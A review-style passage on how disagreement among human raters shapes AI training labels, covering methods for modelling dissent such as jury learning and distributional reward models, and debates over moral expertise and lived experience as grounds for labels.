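Ghafouri and colleagues based these figures on how much each rater's scores varied across different prompts within each theme, such as self-harm, not on repeated questions. They divided this variation by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 0 counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 counts as no better than random.

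A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm and 20 to every prompt about money has a ratio of 0. Another rater gives 90 to a request for self-harm methods and 20 to a question about warning signs in a friend, and makes similar distinctions about money. This rater's ratio is about 1, even though they may have thought harder about each prompt and would give the same scores next year. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts on similar subjects, so careful raters should vary their scores within a theme.

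This could also explain why "inconsistent" raters were more permissive. A rater who judges each request on its details will pass some prompts that mention a frightening subject, while a rater who reacts to the subject will flag them all. Removing the first kind of rater would make the labels stricter without making them more valid.

A rater who is truly inconsistent on a repeated question may still have a view. Someone with a clear standard will waver over a prompt that falls close to it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. People also change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked 1,410 participants to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six scenarios within each session and across sessions. This helps because a rater who contradicts themselves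 within minutes has probably not changed their moral views, while one who answers consistently in each session but differently a week later may have.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true judgment. By this definition, a misclick is an error, but a rater who labels the same item differently on two occasions may have reported an honest judgment both times. Such wavering is neither an error nor a lasting difference of values, so dividing disagreement into only those two categories will misclassify it.

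Consistency doesn't prove that a view deserves weight, since a fixed prejudice is consistent too. Saravanan and colleagues note the same limit in their own measure, which detects lasting disagreement but doesn't show whether it is legitimate.

### Harm and hate speech

Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand prompts, from harmless to plainly harmful, and chose their 150 mostly from the middle of the range. Raters disagreed most about the harm of prompts of medium to fairly high severity, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Different standards would make people disagree more about these prompts, and so would uncertainty about how to apply one's own standard, but carelessness alone would not obviously do so.

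The hate-speech dataset HateXplain provides a more direct test, because its raters highlighted the words that led to their decision. In 43% of disputed test posts, raters were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive", compared with the 25% expected if labels were chosen at random. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo measured the overlap between two raters' highlights as the number of words both had highlighted divided by the number either had. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels for these posts, 58% had an overlap above one half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for raters who chose different labels and 0.57 for those who chose the same one, a difference that is not significant.

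So the raters who disagreed had generally noticed the same content. This is good evidence that none of them had misread the post, but it doesn't show that their thresholds were stable. A rater who hesitates between "hate speech" and "offensive" will highlight the same slur whichever label they choose. Each post had only three raters, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate different thresholds from noise.

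They recommend replacing the two categories with a graduated scale, and cite DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations that uses such a scale and records raters' demographics. A scale would let two raters who place a post just on either side of the line give similar scores instead of opposite labels. It would not settle where a moderator should draw the line.

### How much demographics explain

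In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds predicted little of the variance in harm ratings, though one might expect them to predict disagreement if it reflects values. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. Ratings tended to be higher among people who used social media more or had more experience of online toxicity, and lower among more educated, male and liberal raters.

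Li and colleagues reply that raters' traits could explain only a limited share of the variation in this design, because the prompts range from harmless to extreme and most of the variation is between prompts. A better test would compare ratings of the same prompt and measure how much of the variation the raters' traits explain.

A difference between groups can matter even if it explains only a small share of the variance in ratings. Suppose 10% of raters belong to a group that a set of jokes targets, and they rate the jokes 20 points more harmful on average than everyone else does. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, group membership explains only 4% of the variance. The majority label could still be wrong about how the jokes affect the people they target.

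Demographics can predict much more when a question concerns a group's own status. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and other indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% of respondents wanted to keep the privileges and 48% wanted equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep them, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A developer who saw only the national figures might mistake this division between groups for indifference.

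These results are compatible, because a trait can matter a great deal for one question and hardly at all for the average question. But they create a problem for methods that separate error from valid disagreement by comparing groups. Ivey and colleagues' method gives each group its own true label, so it can count a view as valid if a recorded group shares it. If two members of the same group consistently disagree, however, the method has to treat one of them as mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted which raters were inconsistent, so developers cannot use these traits to find unreliable raters.

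### A rough estimate by type of task

No single percentage describes how much disagreement is error. The evidence supports different guesses for different kinds of judgment:

| Type of judgment | Likely source of most disagreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a detailed rule | Error, or gaps in the rule | Detailed guidelines raised agreement about hate speech from roughly 73% to 94% |
| Scoring greetings and other routine replies | No real preference | Identical replies received very different scores from the same rater |
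| Comparing chatbot responses in general | Taste, plus an unknown share of near-ties | Length and format were among the commonest causes of disputes |
| Judging harm or offence | A mixture of lasting differences and wavering | Rewording moved 17% of scores by over 30 points, but raters with different labels highlighted similar words |
| Political questions about a group's own status | Lasting differences of interest or value | Malaysian groups gave opposite majority answers |

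The estimate for harm and offence is the least certain and matters most for the dispute over dissenting labels. The image study suggests that about a third of the variation raters don't share may be lasting. That proportion could well be higher for moral questions, because people have more settled convictions about them, but neither PluriHarms nor HateXplain has the repeated labels needed to check. Most of the other evidence comes from small samples or from researchers' judgments about why raters disagreed.

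Developers could replace these guesses with measurements fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Adding a "no preference" option would cost almost nothing.

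## How well models can learn from disagreeing labels

Keeping dissenting labels in a dataset helps users only if a model can learn from them. Researchers have developed several methods for this, which need different data and produce different outputs.

| Method | Data it needs | What training tries to match | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several labels per item | The share of raters who gave each answer | A predicted share |
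| One output per rater | Labels with rater IDs | Each rater's own labels | A predicted label from every rater |
| Rater embeddings | Labels with rater IDs, sometimes demographics | Each rater's own labels | A predicted label from a chosen rater |
| Jury learning | Labels with rater IDs and group memberships | Each rater's own labels | The verdict of a jury that the developer specifies |
| Distributional reward model | Preference comparisons | The choice in each comparison | A range of scores for each response |
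| Calibrated ensemble | Several raters' choices on each pair | The share of raters who preferred each response | Several reward models with weights |

### From shares to individual raters

Soft labels record how divided raters are, but not who is on which side. If 60% of raters call a joke offensive and the model predicts a share of $q$, the loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

A model that predicts a 60% chance that the joke is offensive has a loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 99% has a loss of 1.85. If the models were scored against the majority label instead, the 99% prediction would have had the lower loss.

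*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a model with a separate output for each rater. BERT, an early language model, turned each text into 768 numbers, and a small layer for each rater then predicted that rater's label from those numbers. Each rater had labelled only some of the texts, so the loss for a text counted only the raters who had labelled it. Labels from all the raters trained the shared BERT layers.

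One reason to model raters separately is that majority labels can be inconsistent even when each rater is consistent. The hate-speech dataset in that study had 18 raters, about three of whom judged each post. Suppose ten of the 18 always find a certain phrase hateful and the other eight never do. A random panel of three will label the phrase harmless by majority vote 41% of the time. A model trained on majority labels would then receive contradictory examples, while a model with one output per rater would receive 18 consistent sets of labels.

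On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions, the separate outputs predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained the ordinary way. The spread of the predicted labels also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty did. This early work showed that keeping dissenting labels need not reduce accuracy on the majority label. It gave weaker evidence that the model predicted each dissenter's labels well, because it measured accuracy only against the majority.

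Giving each rater a separate output becomes impractical with thousands of raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree into clusters and models each cluster. This took less computation than training a model for each rater and gave better results than either those models or majority labels. However, a rater whose views match nobody else's must still join a cluster, which will mostly reflect other people's labels.

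Rater embeddings represent individual raters without sorting them into fixed clusters. The model learns a list of numbers for each rater and takes it as input along with the text. Raters with similar habits get similar numbers, so when someone has labelled only a few items, the model can also draw on labels from people like them. Film recommendation systems use the same idea.

### Choosing a jury

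*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) built on such recommendation methods and let the developer decide whose predicted labels should count. The developer specifies a jury's makeup, such as six men and six women. The system draws many such juries from the dataset's raters, predicts how each juror would rate a new comment, and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages.

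Suppose the model predicts that 80% of religious raters and 30% of other raters would call a joke about a saint offensive. A jury of 12 calls it offensive if at least seven members do, and the final verdict is the one most of the simulated juries reach.

| Religious jurors out of 12 | Average votes for "offensive" | Juries that call the joke offensive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 11% | Harmless |
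| 6 | 6.6 | 53% | Offensive |
| 8 | 7.6 | 78% | Offensive |

Only the jury's membership changes between the rows, not any individual's opinion. With five religious jurors, only 39% of juries call the joke offensive, so replacing four of the original jurors is the smallest change that reverses the verdict. Gordon and colleagues' system searches for such changes automatically, which lets a developer check how much a decision depends on who is on the jury. Developers can also vary the jury by topic, for instance by adding religious jurors for comments about religion.

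In a test, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries implied by the dataset. This changed the classifier's decision on 14% of comments, but that does not mean the new decisions were better. The system did predict the chosen jurors' ratings more accurately than a model trained on combined labels, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

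### Reward models with a range of scores

These classifiers need records of who gave each label, and preference datasets often lack them. A standard reward model can use a soft label only by moving the scores of two responses closer together. As a result, two responses that strongly divide people get scores as close together as two that hardly differ.

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for hidden context, predicts a distribution of scores for each response. One version uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is then

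$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss for each comparison is $-\log P$ of the rater's actual choice.

Suppose the full answer to the video-game prompt has a mean score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, while the refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula predicts that 60% of raters prefer the answer, as in the original three-to-two split. But a cautious developer can rank responses by the 1st percentile of their scores, which is −3.2 for the answer and −0.2 for the refusal. A policy trained on that ranking would refuse.

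The method also gives a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

One way to detect conflicting labels is to measure how much of the variation in scores the text itself explains. In an experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), this share was 0.89 for helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for harmlessness comparisons alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. The measure therefore detected the conflict without any record of which criterion applied.

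Using the low end of the scores also made the reward model safer. With this rule, a distributional model that assigned probabilities to a fixed set of scores preferred the unsafe response on 13% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for the standard model, but was two percentage points less accurate about helpfulness. Without the rule, the distributional model preferred the unsafe response on 32% of prompts. The safety gain therefore came from the cautious rule, which standard reward models can't apply because they produce only one score.

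The cautious rule does not always protect minorities. In the earlier Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant slightly inconveniences 80% of students and greatly helps the other 20%. Even if a model learned these effects exactly, the low end would be −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so a model following the rule would leave it out.

#### What comparisons leave undetermined

Another problem is that comparisons alone do not determine the predicted variances, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation in the formula above by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

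Multiplying every score by the same positive number would not change which response has the highest low-end score. But raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the scale can differ between prompts without affecting any prediction. A difference in variance between two prompts may therefore be no evidence of which one divides people more.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, that record whether each response's quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation of the response's quality. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its mean must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the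 standard deviation is 2.

The anchors raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 73% to between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, a test for reward models. On a second benchmark, two of the three anchored versions did worse than an ordinary soft-label reward model. These accuracy tests give each pair one correct answer, so they don't show whether the learned variance matches disagreement among people. The anchor labels came from another reward model or AI judges, so a developer who wants the variance to represent people would probably need to collect those labels from people too.

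### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score a response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the video-game prompt, models with a combined weight of 0.6 should score the answer higher, and models with a combined weight of 0.4 should score the refusal higher. A developer then trains a separate policy with each reward model and can show users responses from several policies, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights.

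The method uses how raters split on each pair but doesn't need their identities. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of raters. A number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to keep the average squared error below $\varepsilon$. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, so they add models one at a time and train each to correct the remaining error.

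On four datasets, an ensemble of two to four models was often enough to beat the best possible single model that always picks a winner. On a 60–40 split, that single model has a squared error of at least 0.4², or 0.16. This is an easy standard to beat, because an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels could also predict 60%. The ensemble's main advantage over that reward model is that it produces several distinct policies instead of one.

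The models in an ensemble may not correspond to real groups of people, since many different populations would produce the same pairwise splits. One model might match religious raters on jokes and secular raters on politics. Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population while losing little calibration. That could exclude extreme views, but it could also exclude the reasonable views of a small minority, which can look just as unusual.

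### Scoring predictions when people disagree

Fleisig and colleagues cite Plank's observation that most perspectivist papers still score models against majority labels. A model could do well on such a test while getting every dissenting label wrong. Gordon and colleagues report that a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly accounted for labels from outside the majority, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

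The two main alternatives are to compare the predicted share of raters who chose each label with the observed share, and to check whether the model predicts each rater's label. If a rater gave a 5 on a rating scale, predicting 4 should count as a smaller mistake than predicting 1.

Comparing a model's predicted share with the raters' actual share is unreliable when there are few raters. If 60% of a population finds a joke offensive, the share in a random panel of five will differ from 60% by about 17 percentage points on average, so even a perfect model will appear to be wrong by that much. Predicting each rater's answer avoids this problem, but it penalises a model for failing to predict careless clicks. It would be fairer to ask some raters the same question twice and compare the model's errors with how often the raters contradict themselves.

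### Results from a shared test

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition (LeWiDi) used both kinds of score. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes 15 teams' attempts to predict raters' labels on four datasets. The table shows the errors in predicting individual raters' labels. For irony and inference, the error is the share of labels predicted wrongly. Sarcasm and paraphrase use rating scales, so their error is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, as a percentage of the scale.

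| Task | Number of raters | Error when always giving the commonest label | Error of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a reply ironic? | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| How sarcastic is a response? | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 4 | 36.2% | 8.0% |

The best systems did very well on the datasets with only four raters, each of whom had judged all or nearly all of the items. But those raters had also written explanations of their labels, which the leading systems used, and most preference datasets have no similar explanations. On irony, only the winning system did significantly better than always giving the most common label. The organisers suggest that the large number of raters made the task difficult, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm dataset had even more raters and the winner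 reduced the error there by about a third.

The overall winner showed a large language model as many of a rater's earlier labels as possible before asking it to predict a new one. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information had a negligible effect. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar method that used ten examples per rater. Both teams also did well at estimating how raters split overall, which they did by adding up their predictions for individuals. Demographics helped some smaller models, so they may matter more when a model can't use examples well.

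All the raters in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results show only how well a system can predict people whose earlier labels it has, not new users.

### What happens when chatbots train on the labels

Predicting dissent is useful to a chatbot developer only if it changes how the chatbot behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, and the raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They compared how much five ways of handling disagreement changed the models' toxicity scores.

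| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. This is good evidence against the assumption that safety training requires a single agreed label. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so most of the benefit may come from preserving the degree of toxicity that raters reported rather than each person's view. The amount of data also differed between methods. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, and a rule that kept only unanimous items would have left roughly 260 responses, which alone could explain why that rule did poorly.

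A model's responses can also become less toxic without better representing what dissenting raters wanted. Ali and colleagues scored toxicity with GPT-4o-mini and did not test whether individual raters preferred the new responses.

### Dissenters are the hardest to predict

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested the central promise of these methods more directly. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, measured how often each rater disagreed with others who had judged the same texts, and compared prediction errors across raters within each dataset.

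The algorithms' predictions were less accurate for raters who disagreed more. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the square of the rating scale's range. For example, if an algorithm's typical error were 25 points for an average rater on a scale from 0 to 100, it would be about 30 points for a rater whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

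Some of this gap may come from carelessness. A person who clicks at random disagrees with others and is impossible to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to remove such labels, which is difficult, as earlier sections showed. Researchers could separate carelessness from genuine disagreement by repeating the analysis with only raters who give the same answers when they see an item again.

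But models may also predict sincere dissenters' labels badly. Models that share information between raters shift their predictions towards common patterns, which makes them more accurate for typical raters and less accurate for unusual ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a related weakness in reward models. Training on a comparison improved a model's prediction for it most when the rater had strongly preferred one response, but the model could already handle those comparisons well. They argue that models should use their capacity to memorize for difficult and controversial comparisons instead. In one dataset, the models also did much worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education.

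Perspectivist methods are therefore least accurate for the raters they are meant to protect. This is a serious problem for simulated juries. In the earlier example, suppose 80% of religious raters find the joke offensive, but the model's predictions drift towards the majority view and put the figure at 55%. A jury with eight religious members would then cast an average of 5.6 votes for "offensive", and only 30% of such juries would call the joke offensive. The developer could claim to have given religious raters two-thirds of the seats, yet reach a verdict that most of them reject.

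Dissenters may still be better off than under majority labels, which ignore their views. Gordon and colleagues predicted jurors' labels more accurately by modelling jurors individually than by using a combined model. The newest methods could also narrow the gap. Lowmanstone and colleagues left out language models that learn from a rater's earlier labels, the approach that won LeWiDi, because in preliminary tests they were too expensive and no more accurate. The LeWiDi organisers did not report errors separately for dissenters, but the next competition could easily do so.

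### Sparse labels, cost and privacy

A model can learn a person's unusual view from their own labels only if that person has labeled enough examples. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had about 4,800 labels per rater in their hate-speech data, while Ali and colleagues asked each participant to label only five responses. Collecting more labels from each person costs money, and asking fewer people for more labels makes the sample less representative.

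The methods need different amounts of compute. Training a separate model for each rater multiplies the training compute by the number of raters, while a shared network adds only a small layer for each. A calibrated ensemble needs another round of training for every reward model, plus a separate policy for each if the developer wants to use them all. Showing a language model a rater's earlier labels avoids training a model for that person, but every prediction then takes more compute.

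Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many labels a person had given and how well the algorithms predicted that person's labels. They suggest that people who care about privacy could withhold ratings without getting worse predictions. However, they did not test this by removing anyone's labels, so the finding is weak evidence for that advice. It may also mean that the algorithms relied mainly on other people's labels. In that case, withholding labels would have little effect on predictions for a typical rater, but a dissenter's own labels might be the only evidence of their views.

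Dissenters may therefore have to disclose more than others to get equally good predictions. Rater IDs, demographics and a long record of judgments about religion or politics can also make a member of a small group identifiable. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting such data can burden minorities without giving them a better service. They recommend methods that learn from fewer labels, privacy-preserving training, and letting communities keep ownership of their data.

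## Experts or lay raters as judges of contested ethical labels

Even if a model could predict every rater's label perfectly, the developer would still have to choose whose label to follow. Suppose deaf parents ask a chatbot whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a surgically implanted device that gives a sense of sound. The chatbot urges them to arrange the operation soon so the child "can have a normal life". Four raters judge whether this response is harmful. A doctor says no, because early implants usually lead to better spoken language. A deaf rater says yes, because the response tells deaf parents that lives like theirs are not normal. An ethicist also says yes, because it pressures the parents instead of helping them decide. A randomly chosen member of the public finds it kind and useful.

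The vote is tied, but the raters have answered different questions. The doctor's training helps in judging whether the advice is medically sound, and the deaf rater's experience helps in judging whether it demeans deaf people. The ethicist's training is supposed to help in judging whether giving the advice is wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be an expert on that.

### Whether there are moral experts

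The philosopher C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong. Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, replied that hard moral questions take work that some people are better placed to do. Honesty is usually simple, but it can conflict with charity, as when a wealthy man overpays you and you could give the money to famine relief. To decide what to do, you need to gather information, work out which of it matters, combine it with your moral views and watch for your own bias. Singer argues that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, will reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge and time.

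Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, supports this by comparing moral philosophers with people who research a difficult decision. Such people expect their later judgment to be better than their first reaction, and moral philosophers have done much more of this preparation, with access to other people's arguments and criticism. To show that the improvement doesn't come only from factual knowledge, Lohmar imagines an average person who already knows as much about charities as any philosopher. He finds it very plausible that she would become more reliable about how much she ought to give if she had time to think, the philosophical literature and critics to argue with.

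This argument is persuasive about mistakes, such as inconsistency or an overlooked consideration, but less so when people start from different values. Someone who sees deafness as a loss and someone who sees it as a difference could read the same books for years, each become more consistent, and still disagree about the implant. Lohmar himself doesn't claim that moral philosophers are as reliable as doctors or engineers.

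Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several popular objections to moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree too much. His own objection is that modern moral theories rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use. Philosophers may be better at developing it into a full set of judgments, but he thinks autonomy and democracy give them reasons not to want other people to defer to them. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common-sense morality.

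Grammar offers a rough parallel to Archard's view. A linguist can state rules that native speakers follow without knowing it, but would be wrong to announce that they all speak ungrammatically. Similarly, an ethicist could show raters that they treat two similar prompts differently, but would have less standing to overrule a conviction that nearly all of them share. Uncomfortably, the parallel also implies that critics of slavery had less standing to overrule the common-sense morality that once accepted it in many societies, though they were right to do so.

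*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority side with Singer, believing that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it, though they differ on what it consists of. A profession's confidence in its own expertise is weak evidence, so it helps to look at how philosophers perform.

### Order and wording sway philosophers too

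Researchers have no answer key for moral questions, but they can check whether irrelevant details change people's answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields to look for conditions that would reduce the effect.

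Each participant read two cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other case, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path or, in another version, by dropping a person in front of it through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switching received an average rating of 3.2 when the Switch case came first and 4.2 when it came second. Of the participants who read the Switch case first, 24% gave pushing and switching the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read it second.

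Philosophers showed about the same effects as everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when the Switch case came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The gap between specialists and others was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that specialists are worse, but nothing suggests that they are better. Half of all participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest but were just as sensitive to order.

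Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same options were described by how many would die. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

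Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and lay people. The overall effect was smaller for the philosophers, but not significantly so. In one case, about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, switching between "saved" and "killed" significantly changed only the lay people's judgments. Horvath and Wiegmann accept that this result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

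These experiments measure stability rather than correctness, and raters who label chatbot responses usually have guidelines and see less artificial cases. The results still count against treating an ethicist's quick verdict as a gold label. Philosophers may have more to offer when they examine arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did better than others on short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. A developer could therefore ask ethicists for written reasons, and should randomise the order of their prompts, as for other raters.

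### Deferring to a verdict without its reasons

Some philosophers think it is odd to adopt another person's moral verdict, even if that person is reliable. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) gives the example of eating meat. You can take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems important to make up your own mind about whether eating them is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference is odd because we usually treat one another as peers on moral questions, and deferring to a peer is odd on any subject.

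Hills instead appeals to moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why an action is wrong and to recognise similar cases. People don't gain this ability just by being told a verdict. She adds that someone who gives customers the right change only because a friend said to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Developers collect labels to improve a model's responses, not to become better people, so the point about acting for the right reasons matters little here. The point about similar cases matters much more. If the ethicist just marks the implant response "harmful", a model could learn to avoid the subject of implants. If she adds that the response put pressure on the parents, the developer can look for the same fault in advice about schools or vaccines. Her reason also lets other people check her judgment in a way that the label alone doesn't.

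Hills notes wide agreement that some people should defer, such as those with badly flawed judgment. She cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones thinks Peter should believe women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even if he can't see why.

### Lived experience as expertise

Peter has to rely on the testimony of people who have experienced sexism. In *Testimony of Oppression and the Limits of Empathy*, Sodoma (2024) observes that people often dismiss such testimony out of hand. Something similar happens in data labelling. Fleisig and colleagues cite a review finding that developers rarely recruit raters for their lived experience and tend to treat diversity among raters as a source of variability to correct.

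Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, argue that people have a duty to defer to members of a marginalised group when they talk about experiences that come with belonging to it, though stronger reasons can override this duty. In their main example, a non-binary person tells a restaurant owner that a mermaid or an alien on the sign for an all-gender bathroom is offensive. The owner should normally believe this, because the speaker knows more about the experience and refusing to listen would be disrespectful. Even an owner who isn't convinced should usually take the sign down.

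Separating belief from action in this way is useful to a developer. A developer could change "can have a normal life" to "is more likely to learn to speak" without first deciding whether the deaf rater is right, because the new wording has no downside.

When following the testimony does have a downside, it matters what exactly the rater has learned from experience. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, reads Pearlman and Williams as saying that marginalisation can give people an advantage in moral knowledge. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that deaf people know better than hearing people how such remarks feel and how others use them to belittle deaf people. It doesn't follow that the deaf rater knows whether these parents should choose an implant. That also depends on the interests of the baby, who can't yet express a view, and some deaf adults are glad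 their parents chose the operation.

Members of a group also disagree. Pearlman and Williams recommend giving weight to a consensus within the group and suspending belief if there isn't one, but a single rater can't show whether a consensus exists. If 70% of deaf people found the response demeaning, a randomly chosen deaf rater would have a 30% chance of reporting the minority view.

The people who get consulted are also not a random sample. The philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò, writing in The Philosopher, warns that deference often leads to "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda. A labelling project that recruits through universities or professional networks could have this problem. It could also wear people out, because explaining one's own oppression on demand is tiring and usually unpaid, as Pearlman and Williams note. A developer can at least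 pay raters for this work and let them decline it.

### Activists and crowdworkers on the same tweets

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compares expert and lay raters directly. Feminist and anti-racism activists used a list of tests for hate speech to label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. Crowdworkers recruited without screening then labelled the same tweets.

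| Labels | Share of tweets labelled racist, sexist or both | Kappa with the activists |
|---|---|---|
| Activists | 15.2% | – |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 26.3% | 0.34 |
| Crowdworkers, only where they were unanimous | 14.8% | 0.70 |

Activists flagged far fewer tweets as hate speech than crowd workers did. Knowing a subject well can make a person less likely to condemn something because of an alarming word.

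Waseem concludes that unanimous crowd labels are relatively good and that experts could focus on the tweets the crowd disagrees on. This would save money and spare the experts, who are activists, from reading a lot of abuse. But it would miss any coded insult that the whole crowd failed to recognise, because experts would never see tweets unanimously labelled "neither" racist nor sexist. Having experts label a random sample of the unanimous tweets would show how often this happens.

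Classifiers trained on the activists' labels also scored higher, at about 91 out of 100, compared with 86 for the crowd's. This doesn't show that the activists were right, because Waseem seems to have tested each classifier against labels from the same group that trained it. The activists' labels were also easier to predict because 84% of them were "neither". A baseline whose scores match those of a program that always outputs "neither" scored 78 on the activists' labels and 71 on the crowd's.

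The study can't show whether the activists agreed with one another either, because Waseem treated them as a single annotator to protect their privacy. They could also skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowd never saw those. Some evidence suggests that knowledgeable people disagree about such tweets. Waseem and a co-author, Dirk Hovy, had labelled 2,876 of the study's tweets for an earlier dataset, and the new labels barely agreed with theirs (an average kappa of 0.14). Where the labels differed, Waseem and Hovy had usually seen hate speech and the new annotators had not. But Waseem and Hovy had marked only 96 of those 2,876 tweets as hateful, so the kappa rests on few cases.

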